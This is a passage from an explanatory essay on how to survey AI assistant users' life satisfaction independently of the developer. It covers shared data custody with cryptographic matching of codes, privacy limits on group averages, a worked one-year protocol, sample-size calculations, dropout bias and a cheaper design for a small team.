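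EU legislators adopted the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and it has no category for chatbots. An assistant that answers one person in private does not fit the definition of an online platform, which spreads its users' content to the public. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine, and one inside a designated social network may be covered as part of that service. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, which is enough for designation, but a designation that covers search might not cover other conversations, such as one about someone's marriage.

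Even for a designated service, Article 40 gives access only to data the company already has, and does not require the company to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The company can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

### Dividing custody

The developer's main advantages are its user list and its logs. An outside body has less to gain from high scores and can keep surveying people who have stopped using the product. In a split design, the outside body holds the scores, the developer holds the logs, and they combine only aggregates agreed on beforehand, such as averages for large groups.

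It could work like this:

1. The developer gives every account a random code and sends the outside body the list of codes without names.
2. The outside body draws codes at random, and the developer forwards one invitation to each of those accounts.
3. People who agree to take part give the outside body their own contact details. It draws the final participants from among them, so the developer doesn't know who they are.
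4. The outside body sends all later invitations and stores the scores under the codes.
5. The developer sorts the invited accounts into groups, such as light and heavy users, by rules that both sides have published.
6. The two sides calculate each group's average rating, and the outside body publishes it.

The sixth step looks impossible if neither side may show the other its list, but a cryptographic method can do it. The developer scrambles the heavy users' codes with a secret key. The outside body scrambles them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back. It also scrambles its participants' codes, attaches an encrypted score to each, and sends those to the developer, which applies its own key to the codes. If $x$ is a code that the software has turned into a number, and $a$ and $b$ are the two keys, scrambling means raising $x$ to a power in modular arithmetic, so the order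 makes no difference:

$$(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a$$

A heavy user who takes part therefore has the same doubly scrambled code on both lists. The developer can count the matching codes, but the shuffling prevents it from telling whose they are. The encryption lets it add up the matched users' scores without reading them, and the outside body then decrypts the total. If there are 1,200 matches and the scores add up to 7,800 (invented figures), these heavy users' average is 6.5.

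Averages can still reveal a single person's score. Suppose 1,000 people average 6.8000, and the same group without one person averages 6.8028. The totals are 6,800 and about 6,796, so the missing person gave a 4. Rounding both averages to 6.8 hides that score. The two sides should also set a minimum group size and fix the list of groups in advance, so that nobody can request averages for two groups that differ by one person. Anthropic's appendix describes a similar problem with its own counts. If 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration.

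The developer's counts can correct the outside body's averages. In an invented example, heavy users make up 30% of invited accounts but 45% of respondents. They average 6.5 and light users average 7.0, so the plain average is about 6.78. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives

$$0.30 \times 6.5 + 0.70 \times 7.0 = 6.85$$

The logs can also show whether people who stopped answering had been using the assistant more or less than before, which the outside body couldn't tell from the missing ratings alone.

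Splitting custody has drawbacks. Researchers who see only group averages can't link one person's bad week of conversations to that person's low rating, and every new question needs another agreement. The outside body also has to trust the developer's grouping, so an auditor should be able to inspect the logs, and the developer should deposit its rules and lists before anyone calculates the averages.

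The contract matters as much as the cryptography. It could give the developer two weeks before publication to point out privacy risks and factual errors about its product, with the developer's comments and the replies made public. The developer should not have a general right to approve accuracy or any say over the publication date. If the developer funds the survey, it should pay several years in advance so that a bad result doesn't end the survey.

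An outside body has interests of its own. An alarming result attracts attention and perhaps grants, while a reassuring one may help it keep the contract. A second team should therefore repeat the analysis from the raw scores. If the developer pulls out, the outside body still has the scores and the participants' contact details, so it can continue the ratings, though without the developer's logs.

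## A one-year protocol worked through with numbers

An outside custodian holds the scores, and the developer holds the logs. Every month, the custodian asks people how satisfied they are with their life, from 0 to 10, and then how capable they feel without help from other people or software, always in that order. A third question, about reliance on the assistant, follows only in March, June, September and December, because people can easily act on it. The form arrives in the morning, on a day that software picks at random for each person each month. People answer by tapping, and the assistant never receives a score.

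A random third of participants start in each of January, February and March, which shows how repeating the ratings affects the answers. The developer runs the leak test before the first invitation and again whenever it changes the model or the memory system.

### One rating, from invitation to published average

Nadia is an invented user, and so are all her figures. When she volunteered in December, she installed the custodian's app and gave the developer permission to tell the custodian when her conversations end. Several thousand other people gave the same permission but were never drawn for the survey. The developer sends the end times for the whole group, including Nadia, every morning, so it can't tell who is taking part or when a rating is due.

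On 1 March the software randomly picks the 17th of the month for her ratings. At 7.30 a.m. on the 17th, a time she chose when she joined, the app notifies her that her monthly questions are ready. She taps 6 for life satisfaction, 5 for capability and 4 for reliance. With two more taps, she records that she had no help with her answers and hasn't discussed her scores with an assistant. The last screen gives everyone the same information about where to find help. She sees no chart of her past ratings and gets no receipt by email.

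The custodian stores this under her random code:

| Field | Nadia's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the life question | 1.2 | Shows whether the wording has changed |
| Life rating | 6 | The main series |
| Time of answer | 17 March, 7.41 | Gives the lag |
| End of last conversation | 16 March, 22.40 | Gives the lag |
| Lag | 9 hours 1 minute | Shows how much carry-over is likely |
| Time spent on the question | 5 seconds | Helps to detect careless answers |
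| Help with the answer | None | Allows a second trend without assisted ratings |

In April the developer sorts accounts by the published rules, which put Nadia among the heavy users. The two sides match their scrambled codes and find that 900 heavy users answered in March. Heavy users are 30% of all invited accounts, so her rating has a weight of 0.30/900, or about 0.0003, in the overall average. If she had tapped 7 instead of 6, the average would be higher by that amount, and rounding to two decimal places would almost always hide the difference.

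The custodian publishes all twelve monthly averages together the following February. Under the contract's one exception, the custodian tells the developer at once if an average falls by more than 0.3 points, so that a harmful release doesn't stay in use until the results come out.

### Testing whether the channel matters

This protocol may not be worth the trouble if people would give the same ratings in the chat window. To find out, the custodian can ask a separate group of volunteers for one rating on the outside form, then randomly assign half of them to keep using the form and half to answer the same questions on a fixed card in the chat. Both halves get the same payment, the same reminders, and a notification at the same hour that leads straight to the questions. The custodian hides both sets of scores from the assistant, because if it could see the card's scores, a gap between the two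 averages might come from how it used them rather than from where people answered.

A limited search found no published experiment that compares life ratings inside and outside an assistant's chat in this way. The HopeBot study comes closest, but it compared depression scores, and its users had no history with the chatbot.

Other comparisons of chatbots and forms have focused on written answers. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019) describes a field study of about 600 people, half of whom took a survey with a chatbot and half on an ordinary web form. Across more than 5,200 written answers, the chatbot group disclosed more and gave more relevant, specific and clear responses. But the chatbot probed and commented on what people wrote, which a fixed card doesn't do, and we can't infer from longer answers whether people would also have picked a different number.

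In *Inform the uninformed* (2023), people consented to a study through either a chatbot or a consent form, then took the same survey. Those who talked to the chatbot wrote better answers to the open questions, averaging 5.38 on a quality index against 4.17. They were also slightly less likely to keep giving similar answers to the multiple-choice questions, but that difference was not statistically significant. A conversation may affect how hard people try on a later survey, so politeness would not be the only possible explanation for a gap between the card and the form.

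### How many people the test needs

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the 1.9 in the British survey. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points in December, at the 5% significance level.

With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\text{SE} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

To count as significant, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger, or 2.802 in total. So

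$$0.2 = 2.802 \times 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.802 \times 2}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

That is the number who have to answer in December, not the number who have to start. In Anthropic's study of its users' well-being, 28.5% of the people who answered in March answered again in September, by the counts in A News. If the same share remains here, each group has to start with

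$$\frac{1{,}570}{0.285} \approx 5{,}500$$

people, or 11,000 altogether, more than ten times as many as in the trial that OpenAI and MIT ran. A year may also lose more people than six months did.

Adjusting for the rating that everyone gave before random assignment can reduce these numbers. If that rating has a correlation of 0.6 with the December rating (an invented figure), the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, and each group then needs about 1,005 people at the end and 3,500 at the start. Halving the difference to be detected, to 0.1 points, quadruples every sample size.

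### Why people stop answering

Response rates from EMA research could lead the company to recruit too few people. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* (Williams, Lewthwaite and colleagues, 2021) pooled 68 data sets and estimated that people answered 81.9% of prompts. If the company used that figure, it would recruit only about 1,920 people for each group. If 28.5% of them remained in December, it would have less than a 40% chance of detecting the 0.2-point difference.

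The two percentages measure different things. Half of the studies in the wider review lasted a week or less, and answering most of the prompts in one week is much easier than still taking part in December. The 81.9% is probably too high even for short studies. Williams and colleagues had to exclude 71 studies that didn't report compliance, only half of the remaining data sets gave a dropout rate, and studies with poor compliance may never have been published.

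Making the form shorter would probably not keep many more people answering. The review calculates a burden score by multiplying the number of days, the prompts per day, the questions per prompt and the number of kinds of prompt. Nadia's survey has at most five taps on twelve days, so its score is no more than 60. Among people without a health condition, compliance was 80.5% in the studies with the lowest burden scores (283.5 or less) and 79.1% in those with the highest (1,807 or more). Compliance was lower, at 63%, for questionnaires with more than 26 questions, but that figure comes from only four data sets.

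Experiments have found similar results. Hasselhorn and colleagues found that students who got nine prompts a day felt more burdened than those who got three, but answered just as large a share of them. They list five earlier experiments that also found no effect of frequency on compliance. Questionnaire length may matter more, since one of the five, by Eisele and colleagues, found lower compliance with 60 questions than with 30.

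There is little evidence on whether payment improves compliance. Among the studies of people without a health condition, compliance was 80.4% with an incentive and 77.9% without one, but only six data sets had no incentive, and the studies differed in other ways. For a survey this short, money is probably better spent on keeping contact details up to date and following up missed forms than on larger payments.

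### When the two groups lose different people

Dropout that is the same in both groups mostly costs money. If different kinds of people drop out of the card group and the form group, the averages can differ even when the channel has no effect on anyone's answer.

In an invented example, half of the users are heavy users with an average life satisfaction of 6.4, and half are light users with an average of 7.0. In December, 30% of each kind answer the outside form, so its average is 6.7. The card is in an app that heavy users open anyway, so 40% of them answer it, but only 20% of light users do. Its average is

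$$\frac{0.40 \times 6.4 + 0.20 \times 7.0}{0.60} = 6.6$$

Overall, 30% of people remain in each group, so the totals don't show that the card's average is 0.1 points too low. If people also rated their lives 0.2 points higher on the card, the error would hide half of that effect. Weighting heavy and light users by their true shares corrects the error here, but it can't correct for differences that aren't in the logs.

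Even a slight difference in dropout is a warning sign. Suppose 30% of the card group and 28.5% of the form group answer in December, and everyone who would answer the form would also answer the card. Then one in twenty of the card's respondents would not have answered the form. They could be the happiest 5% or the unhappiest. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, removing the top 5% lowers the average by about 0.22 points, and removing the bottom 5% raises it by the same amount. In the worst case, a 1.5 percentage point difference in dropout could therefore create or hide the whole effect the study is meant to detect.

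The truth is unlikely to be that extreme, and the first rating helps narrow the range. If the people who remain in the card group were already happier before the assignment, part of the December gap existed before anyone saw a card. The custodian should also telephone a random sample of those who dropped out of each group. Only some will answer, and asking by telephone has its own effect on ratings, but that effect should be similar for both groups.

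### What a gap would mean

Suppose the December averages are 7.1 on the card and 6.9 on the form, and dropout doesn't explain the difference. Either average could be wrong. People may be too cheerful on the card because they think the assistant is reading it, or a little too gloomy on the form because it goes to an unfamiliar organisation.

The custodian can check reported use of the assistant against the logs, but has no such record for life satisfaction. Both groups can be asked on how many of the last seven days they used the assistant, and each group's average compared with the logs. If people who answer on the card report two days fewer than the logs show, and people who answer on the form are nearly right, the form is probably the better place to ask about reliance. That result would also be a reason to trust the form more on life satisfaction, but a weaker one, because people may be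 embarrassed about their reliance and frank about everything else.

If the averages are almost the same, the first thing to check is how precisely the difference between them was measured. With 1,570 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.14 points on either side of the observed difference. An observed difference of 0.03 would rule out a true difference of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

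Even a precise estimate of zero difference between the groups would not rule out the assistant's influence on the ratings, because both groups have been talking to it all year. If it has taught its users to call a 5 a 7, they will do so on both the card and the form. Two effects on the card may also cancel out, such as politeness that raises ratings and a remembered conversation that lowers them. To find a lasting influence, the company would have to randomise access to the assistant as well as the channel, which is much harder for a year than for the two weeks in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

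### A version for a small team

Three researchers with no access to a developer's logs can still run a useful survey. They could recruit 400 people who use the assistant and email each of them a link to an ordinary web form on the first Sunday morning of every month. The form would have one life question, answered with buttons from 0 to 10, followed by a question about when the person last used the assistant. The life question should be an official one, copied exactly. A News reports that Anthropic could compare its users with the general public only approximately because its questions and scales differed from those in other surveys.

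If ratings from the same person have a correlation $\rho$, and $n$ people answer in both January and December, the standard error of the average change is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2, $\rho$ is 0.6 and only 28.5% of the 400 people still answer, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.47 points. If 70% still answer, it has the same chance of detecting a change of 0.30 points. Contacting people who haven't answered is therefore the best use of a small budget, and the Character.AI follow-up suggests that most will answer if the team can still reach them.

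The team keeps the fixed wording, the separate form and the morning timing, and it never gives the assistant a score. It gives up most of the rest:

| Safeguard given up | Cheap substitute | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from the logs | People tap how long ago they last used the assistant | Accuracy, since people forget short conversations |
| Random, hidden rating day | A fixed Sunday | An assistant that reads email can predict the date |
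| Staggered starts | Discard the first rating | A measure of what repetition does |
| Leak test | Search a few test accounts' memories for the survey's name | Any sign of a leak that shows only in behaviour |
| Weighting by true shares of use | Ask people how often they use the assistant | A representative average |
| Card in the chat window | None | Any test of whether the channel matters |
| Second team for the analysis | Publish the analysis plan before January | A check on mistakes |

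Public collections of chatbot conversations can't replace the missing logs, because they come from other people and, as Anthropic points out, skew towards casual use. The team can therefore report only how ratings changed among the people who kept answering, not what the average user's year was like.
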